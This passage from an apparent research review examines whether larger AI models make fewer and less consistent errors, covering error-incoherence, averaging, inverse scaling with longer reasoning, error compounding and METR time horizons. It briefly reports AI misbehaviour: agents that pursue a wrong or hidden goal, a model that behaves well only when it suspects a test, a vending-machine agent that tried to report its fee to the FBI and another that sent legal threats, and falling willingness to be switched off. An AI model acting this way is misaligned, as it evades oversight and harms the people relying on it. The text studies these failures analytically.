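### Consistent errors that remain as models grow

Other researchers have found the opposite pattern on factual questions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. For each question, they took a model's answer at temperature zero and 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a self-consistent error when all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing.

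As the models grew, errors that varied between attempts became much less common, while self-consistent errors, which are the same on every attempt, stayed about as common or became slightly more common. To use invented numbers, a small model might get 30 questions in 100 wrong and a large model 10, with each model giving the same wrong answer every time on 5 of them. The large model makes far fewer errors, but half of them would recur however many times the questions were repeated.

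Self-consistent errors are also harder to catch. A common way to detect mistakes is to ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. Tan and colleagues scored such methods on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the science questions, this method scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A detector that used the internal states of a second model as well as those of the model being checked did better. Different models often made different self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which one Qwen model made a self-consistent error, a larger Llama model made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6%. This doesn't contradict the earlier evidence of correlated errors between companies' models, because that evidence came only from questions that both models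 in a pair had got wrong.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Science and trivia questions with short answers are probably closer to the easy end of MMLU, where the Qwen3 models' errors also became more consistent as the models grew. A small model that has partly learned a fact may give several answers, while a large one has either learned the fact or firmly learned a common misconception. A hard problem with many reasoning steps has more places to go wrong, and even a large model may go wrong in a different place each time. Whether a larger model's errors are mainly random or mainly consistent would then depend on the task, and a developer couldn't predict it from the model's size alone.

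### Averaging several answers

The distinction matters in practice because repeated attempts remove only one kind of error. If an operator averages E independent answers from one model, then

error = bias² + variance / E

Hägele and colleagues checked this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging the probabilities in groups of E answers, with E up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias stayed the same, as the formula predicts. The two models in the first table would do as follows.

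| Answers averaged | Small model: total error | Large model: total error | Large model: error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.060 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.225 | 0.030 | 0.33 |
| 32 | 0.203 | 0.021 | 0.06 |

Averaging removes nearly two-thirds of the large model's error and less than a third of the small model's. High error-incoherence can therefore be good news, because it means averaging is an easy way to reduce the error. Voting among *different* models can also remove some bias, to the extent that the models don't share it.

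Averaging has limits for agents because many actions change the situation and can't be tried again. The grocery could ask for four milk orders and average them before sending anything to the supplier, but it can't average refunds that the agent has already paid. On a long job, an agent would have to repeat and compare its decisions before acting on them.

### Criticisms and replies

The original version of *The Hot Mess of AI* drew strong criticism on AI safety forums, including two objections to how it measured incoherence. The first was that people usually call an agent incoherent when it contradicts itself or can't stick to a plan, but the paper measured whether separate attempts at one task produce the same error. The second was that a system that gives the same answer to every question, and is nearly always wrong, would count as perfectly coherent. The researchers accepted that the word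 "incoherence" had caused confusion. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", although it still calls larger systems "often more incoherent" in places.

Critics also pointed out that a ratio doesn't measure how often failures occur. Hägele and colleagues agreed, and wrote in their revised summary that they care mainly about what errors look like rather than how frequent they are. For the capacity argument, this means that neither a rise nor a fall in error-incoherence is evidence of how often larger models break down.

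The researchers nevertheless defended the ratio as a guide to danger. They argued that if a powerful model's failures are nearly all variance, its bad behaviour is unlikely to serve one aim across many copies or over a long time, which is a better position to be in. This is reasonable, because a thousand copies making different mistakes can't easily combine to take control of anything. But a single copy with access to a power station could still cause a catastrophe by accident.

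A more damaging objection is that a model can err consistently on a test without pursuing a wrong goal. A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital has high bias, but it may simply have learned a false fact. Missing or false knowledge probably causes most of the bias on GPQA and MMLU, so the lower bias of larger models shows that they know more and is little evidence about what they would pursue. An agent with a wrong goal may also behave inconsistently on purpose, as a good poker player bluffs on only some hands.

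The researchers replied that an AI secretly pursuing its own goal would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended. That is true if the measured outcome is the one the AI is secretly working towards. But a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would not count as biased, since its answers would then show neither bias nor variance.

Critics also complained that the paper stressed the cases in which larger models became more incoherent, when in most experiments with language models error-incoherence fell or stayed level. One of the researchers replied that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that two of their three kinds of evidence, the survey of opinions and the artificial valley, clearly showed incoherence rising with size. The evidence from real language models was mixed, and it deserves the most weight. The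 revised summary calls the relationship with size inconsistent, which seems right.

Hägele and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model producing text moves through a vast space of possible states, and almost no systems that move through such a space work steadily towards a fixed goal. Critics answered that almost none write grammatical English either, yet language models do because developers train them to. The researchers agreed, and said their point was that every useful property takes effort. But AI companies are already working hard to get agents to finish long jobs, so the argument doesn't show that future agents will stay incoherent.

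These models' errors did vary more on questions that took longer reasoning and in unusually long attempts. The within-question comparison makes it unlikely that question difficulty fully explains this. On the hardest questions, errors did not become more consistent with model size, although one might expect them to do so on every kind of task if size made models steadily better at pursuing wrong goals. This is weak evidence for the third premise.

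Another limit on the paper's conclusion is that the hot mess theory gives no reassurance about goals that developers train in by mistake, as with the AI that classifies every smile correctly and fills the galaxy with them. The paper splits bias into two parts: how far a model's average behaviour departs from its training objective, and how far that objective departs from what people wanted. The researchers thought the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. They expect it would come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing, because growing capability would shrink the variance and the first part of the bias but not the second.

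### When more reasoning gives worse answers

Larger reasoning budgets helped on GPQA, but they reduce accuracy on some tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for such tasks by building three kinds: counting questions with irrelevant details, predictions from data with misleading clues, and logic puzzles with many connected conditions. They also used existing questions about AI safety.

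One counting question mentions an apple and an orange, then adds a friend's riddle that gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a Navel. The task is to count the fruits, and the answer is two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right on questions like this with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% of the time in its longest answers. In their written reasoning, models focused on the irrelevant numbers, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the numbers.

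The researchers varied length in two ways. In some trials they told the model how much to reason. In others they let it decide, took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The weaknesses differed between models:

- DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, fell from 70% to 30% on counting questions with five distracting details as its self-chosen reasoning got longer. It did not show this pattern when the researchers set the length.
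- OpenAI's o3 mostly ignored the distracting details. It did badly when a trivial question resembled a famous paradox, because it tried to solve the paradox.
- In predicting students' grades from their habits, Claude Opus 4 with no reasoning relied mainly on hours of study, which was the best clue. With more reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. A few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.
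- On the logic puzzles, nearly every model did worse in its longer self-chosen answers. When the researchers set the length, the results were mixed.

The grade predictions are the most relevant to breakdowns because the model's first judgement was sound, and further reasoning replaced it with plausible but wrong considerations. The grocery agent could do the same if it started with the sensible view that customers still want milk and then reasoned its way to a theory about changing diets. The model could make this kind of error quite consistently, since it may arrive at the same tempting theory each time, so extra reasoning can add bias as well as variance.

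The results on the safety questions were less clear. As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which it expressed willingness to be switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it hardly changed. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy. Sonnet 4's reasoning also often included doubts about whether its stated preference was real, and answers to a questionnaire don't show what it would do if somebody tried to switch it off.

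Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to reveal failures, so the results are little evidence of how common such failures are. On ordinary arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. In the trials where models chose their own length, a bad start may have caused the long answer, a weakness shared by the within-question comparison in *The Hot Mess of AI*. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes this explanation, in which short answers come from a model that started on the right path and long ones from a model struggling to recover from a mistake. The trials with a set length are better evidence that extra reasoning does harm, but the harm was less widespread in them.

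No retest of these tasks on 2026 models appears to have been published, so some of these weaknesses may well be gone. Research on other tasks suggests the general problem has lasted longer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that extra reasoning began to do harm after about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that extra reasoning did not reliably help on questions that depend on knowing facts, as one would expect if thinking for longer adds no facts. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), extra computation works best when it produces varied, relevant lines of reasoning and there is a dependable way to judge between them. Otherwise it may only amplify a mistake.

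### Random between runs, consistent within one

A further drawback of error-incoherence is that any failure that is rare across repeated attempts at one task looks random, however purposeful it was. On a pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so if a model fails once in a million attempts at the same task, its error-incoherence on that task is 0.999999. The figure is the same whether the model garbled a number in that one attempt or carried out a careful fraud.

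A failure can also start at random and then continue consistently. Suppose the grocery agent decides, in one run out of a thousand, that customers no longer want milk. From then on it competently cancels deliveries, gives the shelf to other products and explains the change to the supplier. A comparison of the thousand runs would show one odd result, even though the agent in that run spent a month working steadily towards the wrong goal. To test the third premise directly, researchers would have to check whether the later steps in failed runs still served some goal, and which one. The experiments on error-incoherence compared outcomes across runs and did not examine this.

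The premise could therefore be true or false for a given kind of task. In the earlier example, a larger model cut incompetent breakdowns from 90 per million tasks to 9 but left all 10 that came from a wrong goal, for a total of 19. The artificial valley suggests the opposite case. If growth instead halved the incompetent breakdowns and removed nine-tenths of those from a wrong goal, 45 and 1 would remain. That total of 46 is more than twice as high, but it may be easier to reduce. If incompetent breakdowns vary from one attempt to the next, an operator could catch many of the 45 by running important decisions several times and comparing the results. The same check might miss the 10 wrong-goal breakdowns in the first example, because every attempt could agree.

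## How errors accumulate over long tasks

One bad inference is enough to set the grocery agent working towards the wrong goal for a month, and a longer task gives it more chances to make one. The fourth premise of the capacity argument is that fewer errors per step mean fewer breakdowns per task. This follows almost by arithmetic if tasks stay the same length and nothing else changes. It is less certain if tasks get longer, if one error makes the next more likely, or if larger models are no better than small ones at recovering from errors.

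### One formula, two readings

Suppose a task has n steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. The system has to get the first step right, then the second, and so on, so the probabilities multiply:

P(success) = p × p × … × p = p^n

Setting p^n to 0.5 gives the length of task that the system completes half the time. That length is ln 0.5 / ln p steps, or roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step.

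| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 steps |

Small gains in per-step accuracy give some grounds for optimism about long tasks. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to the score on a single-step test, but it makes the achievable task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't.

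The pessimistic view is that, at any fixed error rate, a long enough task will almost certainly fail. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, has used this argument against them. He let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so that an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. The trade publication PPC Land quotes the formula from his slides for a seminar at New York University, with the condition "assuming independence of errors". Training can make e smaller, but as long as e stays fixed above zero, the probability of a correct answer still shrinks towards zero as answers get longer.

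Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman had asked whether a model might correct itself as it went along. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but objects to another part of the argument. The formula assumes that errors are independent and can't be repaired, and both assumptions may be false for a system that checks its work.

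A small change to the model shows how much repair matters. Suppose a run that is on track goes wrong with probability a at each step, and a run that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability b. After many steps, the chance that the run is on track settles at

b / (a + b)

If a system has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and a 20% chance at each later step of recovering from it, the system has about a 95% chance of being on track at the end, whether the task has a thousand steps or a million. If it can't recover from errors, its chance of success is p^n, where p is the chance of getting each step right and n is the number of steps, and this approaches zero as the task gets longer.

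The value of b depends on the error. The grocery agent can correct a wrong milk count in the evening, but it can't take back contaminated formula that a baby has already drunk. LeCun's formula still applies to irreversible errors, with e as their rate, however well the system repairs other errors. The reply to him is therefore strong for ordinary mistakes but much weaker for catastrophic ones.

### Time horizons as half-lives

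The research organisation METR measures AI agents by the length of task they can complete. Its original suite had 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and METR measured each task's length by how long people took to complete it. For each agent, METR fitted a curve showing how its success rate changed with task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

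METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon of leading models doubled about every 207 days and the 80% horizon about every 204 days. But the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, and METR had too little data to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for these numbers. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If T is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is

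S(t) = 2^(−t / T)

This is p^n again with minutes in place of steps, and T works like a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any success rate q is T × ln q / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about one seventieth and the 99.9% horizon about one seven-hundredth.

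Under this model, halving the hazard rate doubles every horizon, which would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons grew together. It would also strongly support the capacity argument, because progress that METR can measure at 50% would bring proportional progress at the success rates it can't measure. But Ord calculated that, with a doubling time of seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

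### The case of Claude Opus 4.5

On the original suite, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, but METR estimated it at 27 minutes.

Some of the gap could be noise. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put the lower end of the error bars for the 50% figure at 1 hour 49 minutes, and the note's writer had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But even a 50% horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, so noise could explain the whole gap only if the 80% estimate were also off.

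Another explanation is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose that at any length, half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. An agent never fails on the easy ones, and on the hard ones it has a constant hazard with a half-life of 37 minutes. It completes 60% of the hard tasks that take 27 minutes, so its overall success rate at that length is 80%. It completes practically none of the hard tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes, so its overall rate there is 50%. Real tasks don't divide this neatly, but the example reproduces both of METR's figures even though the hazard never changes during any task.

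Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. For an operator whose jobs all resembled the hard half, a model with a published horizon of nearly five hours would have a 50% horizon of 37 minutes. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, estimates that 80% horizons differ by about a factor of ten between a task of typical difficulty and one drawn at random from the whole range. METR also warns that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. They were fairly similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen.

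### Whether the risk rises or falls during a task

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

Here λ sets the overall length scale, and k determines whether the hazard stays constant (k = 1), falls (k < 1) or rises (k > 1) as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, with little change as models improved. People had a k of about 0.37, so their success rate fell more slowly on very long tasks.

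The shape matters little near the 50% horizon but a great deal for rare failures. METR has since enlarged its task suite, and its May 2026 update, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. The next table shows the other horizons, assuming a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours.

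| Required success rate | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but acknowledges that the data aren't enough to choose between the two, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Opus 4.5's short 80% horizon also puzzled him, because a lower k would have explained it, but the model's estimated k was about the same as other agents'.

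The falling hazard in the data doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works on a task. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the overall curve also has a falling hazard, but only because the agent's successes on long tasks are nearly all on easy ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of this kind is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

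Zhao then tests this with repeated runs of the same task. Two runs of a 30-minute task expose an agent to 60 minutes of possible failure. If the hazard is constant, the chance that both runs succeed should equal the chance of succeeding once at a 60-minute task, even when tasks vary in difficulty. If the hazard rises during a task, the chance that both short runs succeed will be higher than the chance of succeeding at the long task, and if it falls, the chance will be lower.

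Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model in METR's published runs. In the older data, the evidence pointed to a rising risk for all five leading models. The newer data were less clear. When Zhao used only tasks whose length was measured by timing people, not estimated, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

The paper is a single-author preprint, AI tools did much of the derivation, and the method relies on several assumptions that can't be checked against the data, including that hard tasks are equally common at every length and that the first half hour of a one-hour task is like a half-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the start than their length suggests, the figures would look the same even if risk stayed constant during each task. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that lengthens a task and changes nothing else.

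### Making the same task longer

Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment of this type. To separate executing a plan from devising one, they gave the model both the plan and the knowledge it needed. The model received a table that paired words with numbers. At each turn, it got some of the words and had the simple task of adding their numbers to a running total.

Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than small models did, even small models that were near perfect on one turn. This is the best experimental support for the fourth premise, because every model did the same task and only its length changed.

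However, accuracy also fell as the run went on, and the length of the text was only part of the reason. When the researchers filled the earlier turns with wrong totals, the models made more new mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and increasing model size alone did not reduce it. It may happen because models learn to continue text in the manner it began, so earlier errors make further errors more likely. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the effect and let them execute far more steps in a single turn. Meyerson and colleagues' million-move run avoided the problem by generating each move in a fresh call that included no earlier mistakes.

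Self-conditioning violates the independence assumption behind p^n, because one mistake makes later mistakes more likely. For example, a hypothetical model might err on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% afterwards. About 90% of ten-step runs would end without a mistake, so a test of that length would mostly measure the 1% rate.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. Three of the tasks were to keep account balances, follow a changing variable and apply a series of edits to a short string. The fourth, which was closer to an agent's work, was to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link, where each call revealed only the next link. The table gives the proportion of successful runs on this fourth task for five of the models, with their size in billions of parameters.

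| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 (72) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The larger Llama and Qwen models remained reliable over more steps than the smaller ones, but by 16 steps every model failed most of the time. Success rates also fell faster than p^n predicts. If the larger Qwen model had kept the per-step reliability it showed over 8 steps, it would have completed 16 steps about 76% of the time, but it did so only 13% of the time. The small Qwen model appeared to improve between 4 and 16 steps, which suggests that these figures are noisy.

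Across the six open models and all the tasks, Mittal found a weak correlation of 0.36 between per-step reliability and the logarithm of model size. With six models, a correlation that low could easily be due to chance. In long runs, per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Part of this fall may come from the scoring, because an early mistake in an account balance can make later balances wrong even if the model does every later sum correctly.

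Mittal also used an average reliability of 0.61 per step to predict 42% success over 8 steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. Mittal most likely averaged predictions across easy and hard tasks, which gives a much higher figure than raising the average reliability to the eighth power. Operators who measure one overall success rate per step and raise it to the number of steps would therefore underestimate how often their agent succeeds on long jobs.

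In Mittal's experiments, shortening the history the model could see, a common way to save money, made its success rate fall faster as tasks got longer. Removing old text can remove old errors, but it also removes work the model still needs.

### Drifting off course

A run can go wrong without any single obvious mistake. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) studied about 7,000 runs from a public test in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and software tasks three times. In 515 model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Lee compared the attempts within each pair, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty could explain the difference.

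Lee defined the canonical path for each task as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used. Successful and failed runs stayed equally close to this path through the first half of the work, but a small gap appeared by the three-quarter mark and widened by the end. After a call to a tool off the path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path than it was after a call to a tool on the path.

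Lee interprets this as drift that reinforces itself and causes failure. The evidence is also consistent with the reverse order, in which an agent runs into trouble and then tries unusual tools to get out. An unusual approach may also need several unusual calls in a row. Lee estimates that restarting the one-third of runs furthest from the path would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but nobody has tried it on these tasks. Lee concludes that greater capability alone can't make agents reliable, but comparing a model with itself can't establish that because it doesn't test whether a larger model drifts less.

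Repeating a failed action is a more specific kind of error. An agent program usually adds the failed call and the error message to the model's input so that the model can learn from them. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured the effect on six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). Among four possible next calls, the average probability of the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

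The models were mostly copying the failed call from the text. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, most of the effect remained, so the call's presence mattered more than the message's content. Instructing the models not to repeat failed calls didn't help, but describing the failure without quoting the call removed about three-quarters of the effect.

In one family of models, the probability of repeating the failed call fell with size, from 0.88 at 135 million parameters to 0.75 at 360 million and 0.48 at 1.7 billion. If the trend continued, the effect would vanish between 20 and 79 billion parameters, depending on which model one left out of the calculation. Gumaan gives that range mainly to warn against extrapolating from such small models.

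### Obstacles that a better model still meets

Larger models make fewer mistakes of their own, but external problems, such as a supplier running out of milk, occur just as often whichever model is used. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on external obstacles. The researchers took questions from Spider, an existing collection that pairs questions with database queries, enlarged the set, and used a program to turn the queries into a library of 4,450 functions. An agent could answer each of the 830 test questions by calling these functions in at least two separate ways. The researchers then disabled the function the agent tried first and told it explicitly that the function was unavailable and that it should try another.

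Accuracy fell sharply for every model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped from 71.4% to 41.1% and OpenAI's GPT-4o from 60.5% to 38.4%. The five main models lost between 36% and 45% of their original accuracy. When Wang and colleagues compared sizes within the Llama and Qwen families, larger models generally answered more questions but lost just as much accuracy when a function failed.

For the fourth premise, this means a larger model may break down less often from its own slips but about as often from outside events. Suppose 100 tasks in 10,000 break down after a slip and another 100 after an outside obstacle. If a larger model makes 90% fewer slips but recovers at the same rate, the total falls from 200 to 110, well short of the tenfold improvement that a test of single steps would suggest.

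The limit may not be permanent. Much of the difficulty was in finding an alternative to the disabled function. When one of the Qwen models had only three functions to choose from, disabling one hardly affected it. Wang and colleagues also left reasoning models out of their main comparison, and every model they tested is now several generations old.

### Businesses that never recover

The clearest breakdowns over long tasks come from Backlund and Petersson's simulated vending machine business, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to report the daily fee it was charged to the FBI. The agent started each run with $500 and had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices, get the machine filled and pay the fee. These tasks are easy over an hour, but a run could last 2,000 messages, and an order forgotten in the first week could still affect the business months later.

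Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, compared with about $840 for a person who did the task once. Its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged about $900, and its worst run ended below $400. Every model had runs that went wrong. In some, the model misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and in others it fell into a long loop about something irrelevant. Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a supplier had cheated it and sent increasingly extravagant legal threats.

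The original mistakes were small and easy to repair. An agent that wrongly thinks its stock has arrived can check the storeroom or wait a day. In the recovery model, b had dropped almost to zero because the agent built each new conclusion on the last and stopped testing any of them. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between the collapses and when a model's input filled up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to have caused them.

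The 15 profitable AutoVend runs suggest that the models of 2026 do much better at this kind of work. AutoVend is a different simulation, so the comparison is only approximate, and 15 runs can't rule out an occasional collapse. If each run had an 18% chance of collapse, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 15 runs.

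## Whether newer models are more reliable as well as more capable

The most direct test of the capacity argument is to measure whether reliability improves as fast as capability across successive models. The best-known early results, from 2024, were discouraging.

### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. Some were raw models, trained only to predict text. The rest were also trained to follow instructions, in some cases with human feedback.

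The models had to add numbers, unscramble anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions, and transform information, for example by rescheduling an agenda. To find out whether mistakes occurred where people would expect them, the researchers surveyed people about how hard the questions seemed. For most tasks, they then picked a simple feature that matched the replies, such as the number of letters in an anagram, and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35, and unscrambling "acknowledgements" about 97.

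Larger and further-trained models got more questions right, and models generally did worse on questions that people found harder. But they still made errors on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right on any task. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 made almost no errors on questions up to medium difficulty.

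The researchers also counted answers that avoided the question. These almost disappeared in GPT-4, and wrong answers replaced many of them. In an invented example, an old model gets 20 questions in 100 right, gets 20 wrong and avoids 60, while a new one gets 60 right, gets 35 wrong and avoids 5. The new model is far more capable, but it gives nearly twice as many wrong answers. Whether it is less reliable depends on how bad a non-answer is compared with a wrong one. People checking the answers often accepted wrong ones as right, and this was fairly uncommon only for easy additions and for anagrams of a wider range of difficulty.

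Zhou and colleagues phrased each task in 15 natural ways and found that the further-trained models' results varied less with the wording, although some variation remained at every level of difficulty. For example, a model might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed at "3913 + 92 =".

Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads an AI research group at the university UOC, was one of the outside experts Science Media Centre Spain asked for comment. He called the paper interesting and careful, and summarised it as saying that larger models become less reliable on simpler questions. This slightly overstates the results, which mostly show a lack of improvement on those questions. Another expert noted that such a study has to fix its set of models. This is a limitation because models soon go out of date, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that they had left out models that use tools or sophisticated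 reasoning.

Non-answers are also not always a sign of caution. Raw models often responded to a question with text that nobody could interpret as an answer. A model that stops doing this has not necessarily become worse at recognising its limits.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later posted dozens of examples, which they described as anecdotal, of the same faults in models released in 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The examples show that the faults persisted in those models, but not how common they were. All of those models have since had several successors.

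### Wrong answers in the answer key

Errors on easy questions are hard to study because some of them are mistakes in the test's answer key. If a test has 1,000 questions and its key is wrong on 20, a perfect model scores 98%. A model that makes ten real errors scores about 97%, and one that makes a single real error scores about 97.9%. Their scores differ by less than a point even though one fails ten times as often as the other, and a developer could easily dismiss any differences above 97% as noise.

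In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from fifteen popular tests to remove wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording. The leading models of the time still failed at some simple tasks, including primary-school word problems, and consistently struggled with certain kinds of problem.

Models can also score better when a test's answer key has no errors. In the airline part of *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, 24 of the original 50 tasks contained errors. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, the agents' accuracy rose, and so did nearly all their scores for safety and for judging their own success. If the key is wrong, an agent that is rightly sure it solved a task looks overconfident. The agents' consistency from run to run did not reliably improve, so wrong answer keys don't seem to explain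 most of their inconsistency.

### Succeeding on every attempt

The paper that introduced the test, *τ-bench* (2024), also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

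pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

Suppose the grocery agent handles the same refund request five times and gets it right four times. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of them leave out the failure, so pass^3 is 4/10, or 40%. Every choice of three includes a success, so pass@3 is 100%. The agent's average success rate is 80%. (Cubing 80% would give 51%, but cubing a rate from a few runs overestimates the true figure on average.)

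*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these formulas assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next. Someone testing the grocery agent would have to reset the accounts before each attempt, because a customer who has already received a refund is a different case.

Current agents still show large gaps between the two measures. On one group of 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of tasks and all three times (pass^3) on 31%. It never succeeded on another group of 18 tasks, where 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero and the best, GPT-5.6-luna, scored 11%. A low pass^k can therefore mean either that an agent is inconsistent or that it can't do the task.

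Kimi K3's gap on business tasks was even wider, but *One Success Isn't Reliability* counted crashes and connection errors as failures. The agent also had to leave the database in exactly the expected state. A company running the agent would probably count failures the same way, but the model may not have caused all of them.

*SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the average success rate, which gives one way to compare consistency between models of different ability. For GPT-6 Astra on the business tasks, the ratio for 20 attempts is about 0.80. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), an older test of whether agents can reproduce published research, GPT-4o solved more tasks than the smaller GPT-4o-mini but was no more consistent on the ones it could solve. GPT-4o had an average of 22% and a pass^3 of 9%, a ratio of 0.40, while GPT-4o-mini had 16% and 7%, a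 ratio of 0.43.

However, the ratio doesn't fully separate consistency from capability. If an agent has the same chance p of success on every task, the ratio for three attempts is p², which is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.81 when p is 90%. A more capable agent would therefore get a higher ratio even if its failures were erratic in the same way.

### Four dimensions of agent reliability

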